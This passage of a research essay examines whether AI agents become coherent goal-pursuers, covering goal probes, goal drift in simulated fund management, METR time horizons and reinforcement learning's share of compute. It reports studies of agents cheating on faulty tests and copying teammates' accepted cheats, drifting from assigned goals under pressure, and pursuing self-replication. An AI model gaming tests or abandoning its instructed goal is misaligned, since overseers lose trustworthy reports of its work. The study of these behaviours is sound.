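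The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned from its training text that keys matter in games, and this sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt.

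Probes, small classifiers that learn to read information from a network's internal activity, recovered a rough map of the grid, with about 70 to 75% of squares correct. Positions were blurred, but the estimates for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off. On this recovered map, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered one, so the agent may have been heading sensibly for a goal whose position it had slightly wrong.

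That figure probably overstates the role of mistaken beliefs. The agent has only four moves, and on an open grid two of them are often optimal, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. The share of wrong moves that fit the map was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes, which is the pattern chance matches would produce. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the recovered map did, with about 87% accuracy.

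The researchers used another probe to predict the agent's upcoming moves. It predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time when applied to the network's activity after the model had reasoned. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but the map harder to decode. When the researchers altered a single layer's activity at the places where the probes read it, the agent's behaviour didn't change. The probes show that the information is present, but it is still unclear whether the agent uses it there.

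### Whether goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. A mouse that runs to the cheese in a grid may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Its behaviour there fits all three goals, though they would lead it to act differently in a grocery store. The mathematics also becomes much harder with two mice, since each may act on what it expects the other to do.

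They doubt that looking inside a network solves the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This test is harder than Arghal and colleagues' test, in which probes read a single network's activity as it worked on a known grid. Still, the result suggests that a probe built for one model may fail on another, which would be a problem when comparing models.

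Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can still be useful rules of thumb if researchers state their assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues had already recommended reading their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals. This reply works well for tracking a trend. If forecasters choose the variables before training and apply the same test to every checkpoint, a change in the score must come from the model, even though another observer might have chosen different variables. The objection is stronger when the score is low, because the system may be pursuing something the chosen variables leave out.

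### Goal drift in long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent to pursue one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. They then used emails and news articles to push it toward another, such as profit, without telling it to change goals. If an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

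All four models drifted when the instructions stated the goal only briefly. With profit as the assigned goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Instructions that called profit the "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply.

In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit first to raise money, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of pursuing profit, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading.

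When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the instructions and the decision was not its main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, agents increasingly failed to act on their goal as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

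Some of this drift may reflect a stable aim. Messages were most effective at causing drift when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by saying that a change of strategy would help pension funds. An agent trained to be helpful could be pursuing that aim throughout, at the expense of the goal in its instructions. Low drift is also limited evidence of coherence. An agent that never drifts is coherent within a task, but it would pursue the opposite goal just as steadily if it were next instructed to. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

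### Cheating that depends on context

More recent evidence comes from agents that can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The agents were told not to write code specially to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

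Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison was not controlled, since some problems may be easier to cheat on, so Vaid also ran an experiment with cheats planted in the record. Without a planted cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat in view 96% did. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Luna's rate was already high without a planted cheat (30 of 68 agents), largely because the instructions in this experiment mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

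These models had the same weights and rule in every condition, so they were not making a fixed trade-off between passing tests and obeying rules. One could argue that they had a stable aim, to do whatever the people in charge would accept, and that the record changed their beliefs about what that was. An expected-utility maximizer can change its behaviour in this way. The models often mentioned the earlier acceptance in their reasoning, and far fewer copied a cheat when the record marked it as rejected.

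That defence doesn't explain all the results. After an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. When a note said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% copied the cheat. An agent that wanted approval would have had little reason to copy it. Vaid suggests the record also provides a working method, which models tend to imitate, much as the trading agents seemed to imitate their own past replies.

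The tendency to cheat lasted only as long as the context did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for other agents. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

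Google DeepMind saw cheating spread similarly among agents working on mathematical conjectures, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques.

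For most of the models Vaid tested, this is strong evidence against cross-context coherence, at least for this trade-off. It is less reassuring about safety, because many copies of a model can misbehave together after reading the same record, without any goal that lasts beyond it. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the rule in every condition and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The most coherent model in the study was also the best behaved. Its good behavior may not extend to other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

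### Comparisons across checkpoints and model sizes

None of these studies followed a score through training. MacDermott and colleagues and Xu and Rivera used toy environments, and Arghal and colleagues studied one finished model. Everitt and colleagues suggest using their score as a training metric, but they tested only released models, which differ in size, data and post-training all at once. Vaid's models differ in the same ways.

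The trading simulation comes closest to comparing model sizes, because it included a stronger and a weaker model from each of two developers. In each pair, the stronger model drifted less when it had to switch goals but more when it had brief instructions to maximize profit. The two conditions gave opposite results, and two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

Everitt and colleagues' method would suit comparing checkpoints because it adjusts for ability. If reinforcement learning made a model better at measuring blocks but no more willing to measure them, its task results would improve without raising its goal-directedness score. Early checkpoints may be hard to test, though, since a base model often doesn't follow instructions well enough to attempt the task. Vaid's experiments suggest a second test, running each checkpoint with and without an accepted cheat in view and recording the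 difference in how often it cheats. A shrinking difference would show that the model was making this trade-off more consistently, but the difference would also be zero for a model that always cheated, so developers would need to report both rates.

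## Length of the tasks a model can complete

Time horizon is the candidate forecasters know best, because METR's chart of it appears in many arguments about how fast AI is advancing. Time horizon also has the most obvious connection with coherence, since an agent that completes a 27-hour job has presumably kept to one aim throughout.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires skilled professionals with an average of about five years of experience, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. The professionals have never seen the project, so METR compares their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

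METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) describes the curve with two numbers, $h$ and $\beta$. On a task that takes a person time $t$, the agent's predicted chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50% horizon is $h$, since the fraction equals one half when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting that chance to 80% and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. With a slope of 2, its 80% horizon would be an hour.

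The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As METR acknowledges, an agent that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

Task length is different from context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once), an agent's running time, and the length of training episodes. For example, METR wouldn't call finding one fact in a ten-million-word archive a long task, because many readers could divide the archive between them.

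### How fast the horizon is growing

The length of the tasks that models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR, and the best models of March 2025 managed tasks of about an hour. Growth has since sped up. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

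The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such estimates are uncertain partly because there are few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 times were estimates.

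*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much these uncertain human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Many of them would presumably have needed longer, so counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true trend is steeper than the published one. This possible bias remains untested because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

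The choice of tasks affects the trend more than the human completion times do. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the set of 228, its horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for AI on 228 tasks and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

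The growth rate also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the 50% horizon with the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Because people also fail more often on longer tasks, both success rates fall with task length, and a small improvement in the model can move the point where they cross to much longer tasks. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable growth models fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The horizon is clearly rising fast, but the data don't support a specific date for when it will reach one year.

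### Judgement and everyday work

The longest horizons come from verifiable tasks, which a computer can score. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research and development.

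Records of work inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But on ordinary delegated work, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its leading models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and noted that people remain involved even where some components are becoming automated.

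Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two companies' internal data with forecasts based on METR's chart. An extrapolation to the best models of September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which comes from converting scores on a general index of AI capability into time horizons. When Naam compares each company's model with the estimate for that same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

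The comparison doesn't fully support Naam's conclusion that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, while a researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a vague request that depends on last week's conversation. Some requests may also be impossible, though Naam lists and answers this objection. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. But researchers choose what to delegate, and if they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate can stay level while ability rises.

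Time horizon is an imperfect sign of coherence, because an agent that can follow a precise specification for 27 hours may do poorly on a much shorter job where it has to work out the aim. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The failure-rate arithmetic

Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counting in hours of skilled human work. If $\lambda$ is the rate of such mistakes, the agent gets through a task of length $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. The horizons follow by setting this to 0.5 and to 0.8:

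$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.693}{\lambda}, \qquad t_{80} = \frac{\ln 1.25}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.223}{\lambda}$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than about 25 minutes.

This agent has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour. To double its horizon to 54 hours, it has to lower that rate to 1.3%. A developer could achieve this by removing small slips, such as misread file names and forgotten tests, without changing the agent's aims, so a large increase in time horizon can come from small changes in the agent.

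Real ratios are lower than 0.32. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures from August 2025 for two OpenAI models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon METR reported | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |

The ratio appears to be even lower in OpenAI's internal figures. If a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours means the 50% horizon is around two hours, then an 80% horizon of 12 minutes gives a ratio of about 0.1.

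A low ratio means that agents do worse on short tasks, or better on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. Self-correction, which would be a sign of within-task coherence, doesn't lower the ratio on its own. If an agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes throughout a task, the mistakes it misses still occur at a constant rate, a tenth as often. Both horizons become ten times longer and the ratio stays at 0.32. The ratio falls only if the agent gets better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as it works, perhaps because it has learned the code.

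A mix of easy and hard tasks has the same effect, even without self-correction. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of one hour on half the tasks of every length and 30 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. Over all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 3.6 hours and its 80% horizon about 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. Impossible tasks lower the ratio further. If 15% of the tasks were impossible and the rest had a single constant failure rate, the ratio would be 0.11, close to OpenAI's internal figure.

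METR's data favour the view that a model can reliably do some tasks of a given length and not others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts would have all gone the same way on only about 3% of the tasks. Length evidently affected whether the agent succeeded less than the word "horizon" suggests.

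The ratios themselves are also uncertain. METR fitted the 2025 figures with a penalty term that it later removed as a mistake, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. A better way to measure self-correction is to plant an error in the agent's work halfway through a task and record how often the agent finds it.

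### What a long task demands of an agent

An agent might be given a task that would take a person 20 hours, such as finding out why a company's accounts program gives wrong totals about once a month. If it discovers a slow database query early on, it has to return to the totals instead of spending all its time improving the query. If its first theory turns out to be wrong, it has to notice this and undo the changes it made. It also has to decide how many months of records are worth checking. Models can be poor at such decisions even when they have the necessary skills. Everitt and colleagues found that models measured blocks less carefully when measuring was the first step of a larger task.

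Success on many such tasks limits how incoherent an agent can be. If an agent completes half of its 27-hour tasks, losing track of the aim can have ruined at most the other half. Under the constant-rate assumption, such failures occur in no more than 2.5% of hours. A longer horizon tightens this limit, so time horizon is evidence of within-task coherence, although the remaining failures vary more between attempts as the attempts get longer.

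The limit is looser than it looks because task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. METR explains that agents take fewer actions than people, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A task that takes a person ten hours of reading and trial and error may be short for a model that already knows the answer. Some of the growth in time horizon must therefore come from knowledge and skill, which reduce how long the agent has to hold an aim. Counting the agent's actions on each successful run would help to separate this growth from growth in how long the agent can hold an aim.

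### Long tasks without a single steady agent

A government can build a railway over 15 years, even though ministers change and few of the people who planned it remain when it opens, because files, budgets and deadlines keep the project going. The same government may spend 10 million for every life it saves through safer roads, while its health department refuses treatments that would save a life for 1 million. Moving 10 million from roads to health would lose one life on the roads and save ten through treatment. The government therefore follows a dominated strategy by its own standards, year after year, while completing tasks far longer than any on METR's list, because the systems that keep the railway on schedule do not make the two departments' spending consistent.

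Something similar can happen in software. Suppose an engineer divides the conversion of a large program into 400 short steps. A fresh copy of a model does each step, sees only the output of the step before, and succeeds 95% of the time. Without checks, the chance of getting through all 400 steps is about one in a billion. If an automatic test catches every error and each step gets up to three attempts, the chance rises to 95%. No copy of the model pursues anything for longer than a few minutes, and the engineer made the plan that connects their work.

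METR excludes tasks that anyone could trivially split, so its measurements would not count this pipeline if the split were obvious. But for many large jobs, finding a good split is the hard part. A model that finds the split itself has done some of the work of keeping the whole job directed at its goal, whereas if an engineer finds it, the system's long horizon is mostly evidence of the engineer's ability.

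Most agents fall between these cases because they depend on a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the loop it acts in. A scaffold may repeat the instructions at every step, keep a list of unfinished work, or prevent the agent from stopping before the tests pass. When METR changed scaffolds along with its other testing software in January 2026, o3's horizon on the older tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. Both o3 and GPT-4o succeeded significantly more often with the old setup, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the newer tasks the difference almost vanished, with o3 at 116 minutes in the old setup and 119 in the new one. Both setups gave the models tools and managed the loop, so the comparison can't show how the models would do without that help.

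Whether to credit the model for tasks it completes with a scaffold depends on what is being forecast. Someone worried about a deployed product should measure the model and scaffold together, since any harm would come from the combination. Someone who wants to know whether training is producing coherent agents should remove the scaffold's reminders and checks one at a time and compare how far the horizon falls at each checkpoint.

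### Time horizon and consistent trade-offs

The evidence above has little bearing on cross-context coherence, and direct measures of coherence give mixed results. Fitted utilities predicted choices better in models with higher benchmark scores, which presumably also have longer time horizons. But on the finer test with seven-step ladders, Llama 3.1 8B passed slightly more curves than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning on. Llama dates from 2024, when even GPT-4o had a horizon of only about six minutes, while GPT-5.4 belongs to a generation with horizons of several hours. This comparison shows that a model with a much longer horizon doesn't necessarily score better, though one result doesn't refute a link between horizon and coherence.

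An agent with an unlimited time horizon could complete any task, however long. Suppose it receives a thousand assignments, each with a precise standard of success, such as designing one bridge for the lowest cost and another for the longest life, or winning an election for one party and then for its rival. The agent needs excellent judgement about how to meet each standard, but it doesn't need a view about how much cost matters compared with durability, or which party should govern, because each assignment settles that.

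A second agent might have a fixed utility function of its own and complete all thousand assignments because this earns it money or trust it can use later. Its time horizon would also be unlimited, so no time-horizon score could distinguish the two agents, though the difference would matter greatly to a forecaster. An unlimited horizon is therefore compatible with coherent agency but doesn't require it.

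Someone who expects longer tasks to produce maximizers can reasonably reply that the instructions for a long enough task can't set a precise standard for every decision. "Design this bridge for the lowest cost" is a complete instruction, or nearly so, but a manager told to "run this company for the next ten years" has to weigh wages against prices, speed against safety and present profit against future growth, thousands of times, in situations nobody foresaw. A manager who weighs them differently each time wastes resources, just as the government with two departments does. A long enough task also includes contexts that used to be separate. Over ten years the company will hire people, write software, negotiate contracts and defend itself in court, so a model that steadily pursued one aim throughout this task would already be coherent across most kinds of work.

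That last step is hard to resist for a single agent with a single enormous task.

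## Share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning

Models learn to finish long tasks mostly through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a whole attempt based on its result. If rewarding results is what makes models pursue aims, coherence should grow with RL's share of training compute.

### What the share leaves out

The share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning (RL) can rise because of more RL or less pretraining, so a forecaster also needs the absolute amount of RL compute. For example, an RL run that uses 10 units of compute makes up 9% of the total when pretraining uses 100 units (10/110 ≈ 0.09), but 50% when pretraining uses 10 units. The model practises the same tasks and receives the same number of rewards in both cases.

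RL is also only one part of post-training. Developers fine-tune models on example answers, and some first add continued pretraining, which is more text prediction on specialised data, but neither method rewards the model for results. The compute a company reports for "post-training" or "our own training" is therefore an upper limit on RL's share.

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether compute is measured by spending or by calculations performed. During RL, a model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's top speed. For RL, they give 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. If a developer spends half its training budget on RL and pretraining runs at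 25% of top speed, RL's share is 50% by spending. By calculations, its share is 33% if RL runs at 12.5% of top speed and 17% if it runs at 5%.

All these figures cover only the final training run, which uses a small part of a company's research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A laboratory could spend a year refining its RL methods on test models without changing RL's share of the training compute for the model it sells.

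### Whether the share is rising

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes more detail about its training compute than most developers. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million chip-hours of training, including 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek then built the reasoning model R1 on the same base, and its 2025 paper in *Nature* reports that the additional work took 147,000 chip-hours, nearly all of it RL. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

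Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone much further. It builds its Composer models on base models that other companies have trained. For Composer 1.5 it scaled up RL twentyfold, and post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining, according to the agency Digital Applied. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president's estimate that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%.

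| Model | Share of total compute | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | All post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | RL and some data creation |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 9% | All post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 50% | All post-training |
| Composer 2 | About 75% | All of Cursor's training |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | All of Cursor's training |

Composer 2 and 2.5 share a base model, so the last two rows imply that Cursor's own compute rose from 3 times the base's to 5.7 times. These figures include more than RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage of continued pretraining on code before RL, and nobody outside the company can separate that stage's compute from RL's. Cursor is also an unusual case because it wants a model for one kind of work and starts with a base that has most of the general knowledge it needs.

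The leading laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss curves in late 2026, but these don't show how much RL came afterwards. The other evidence is indirect and rests on timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capability began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when laboratories turned to reasoning models and RL. RL compute has very probably grown at these companies, but it is harder to tell whether its share of training compute has grown, because they also kept improving pretraining.

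### How the best split changes with the budget

Developers have an economic reason to raise RL's share of training compute as they spend more. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, worked this out for chess, where they had enough compute to vary both stages of training. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 if the model made any mistake. The experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

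One formula fitted the results well:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $R$ is the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, $L$ is the pretraining loss, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL compute, measured against a fixed reference amount $C_{\text{ref}}$. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, $g$, to the score, and $g$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens $T$. Pretraining therefore raises the score at any level of RL compute and also increases the gain from further RL.

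With a small budget, starting RL early was a mistake because the model was still too weak to benefit much. With a larger budget, additional pretraining brought diminishing gains, and the compute was more useful in RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best training runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues then used the formula to predict the best split for other model sizes. The predicted RL share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

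These percentages should not be applied to commercial models. The largest budget in the prediction was $10^{21}$ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$, a ceiling 100,000 times higher. Shen and colleagues describe the relation between pretraining and $g$ as a local trend that no longer holds once a model has nearly mastered the puzzles. They repeated part of the work with a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, and lower pretraining loss again predicted better results after RL. Cursor found the same for code with a smaller model from the Qwen family. Neither check tested how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL.

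The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on how the developer measures success. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed to succeed only once, RL did little for the larger models, and using the extra compute for pretraining often helped more. By contrast, when Cursor trained Composer 2, the average score and the best score from several attempts rose together.

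### What RL compute buys

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that RL is a good use of compute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much a model can learn from pretraining and from RL. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In RL, it may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens to get one pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information. (It carries a full bit only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits.) Ord estimates that RL makes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information available per hour of training than pretraining does.

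A later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), draws on OpenAI's published charts. By Ord's reading, using about 10,000 times as much RL compute in training improved a model as much as letting it do 100 times as much reasoning when it answers. Ord argues that scaling up RL seemed to take little compute only because developers started with so little. The invented figures below show why further increases eventually take much more.

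| Pretraining compute | RL compute | Total | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% |

If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same improvement, as in the chess formula, then the first increase takes 9 more units, the second 90 and the third 900. The share rises by 8 percentage points in the first step and 41 in each of the other two, even though the improvement is the same each time.

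The best reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is how people happen to phrase things, whereas a reward depends on whether the model's own behaviour worked. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports this by comparing pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149, while GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores only 137.

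Developers can also make the feedback more informative. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, then makes hundreds of correct calls and succeeds. The mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act there as it would have acted with the hint. This supplies far more than one bit per attempt. Ord's argument is still a good guide to how much compute RL needs, but not to how much RL changes a model's behaviour. A laboratory whose RL share is already 50% can't repeat its early gains without a large increase in compute.

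### The dispute over limits on pretraining loss

The share has become a policy question. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan replied in December that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback, visible in the scores above, is that a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Another is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker.

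According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more into RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI has blamed its own environments for similar trouble, according to Fortune (2026).

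The prediction about incentives is plausible. If a rule held pretraining at 100 units of compute while a company increased RL from 100 to 900, RL's share of training compute would rise from 50% to 90%. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that the post by OpenAI's Pachocki already lists progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. They still think a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

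The claim about risk has less support. A faulty environment rewards the wrong behaviour, and a model may learn that behaviour from a small amount of RL, while ten times as much RL in sound environments might do no harm. Anthropic's evidence therefore concerns the quality of RL more than its share of training compute. Kaplan proposes that laboratories track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, but none of these measures coherence either.

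### Models before and after RL

Few researchers have run the same coherence test on checkpoints from just before and just after RL. GLM-4.5's much higher pass rate on the ladder test reflects all of its post-training, as well as a change in the scoring method.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the study that addresses RL and goals most directly. It examines instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which a system adopts because they help it achieve something else. He, Li and colleagues expected more of these goals in models such as o1, which developers train with RL that rewards results, than in models that learn from human judgements of their answers. They describe cases that fit this expectation, including a model that pursued self-replication when asked to make money. But training on human judgements is usually RL too, with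 a different source of reward, and other differences between released models also confound the comparison.

A better comparison would use models with nearly the same pretraining loss in Kaplan's data, such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Differences within such a group are probably due more to post-training than differences between models usually are. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, with capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Researchers could give each series the ladder test, with reasoning switched off where possible, and see whether the pass rate rises with the capability score. Equal loss doesn't prove that the models share a base, so checkpoints from one run would be better still.

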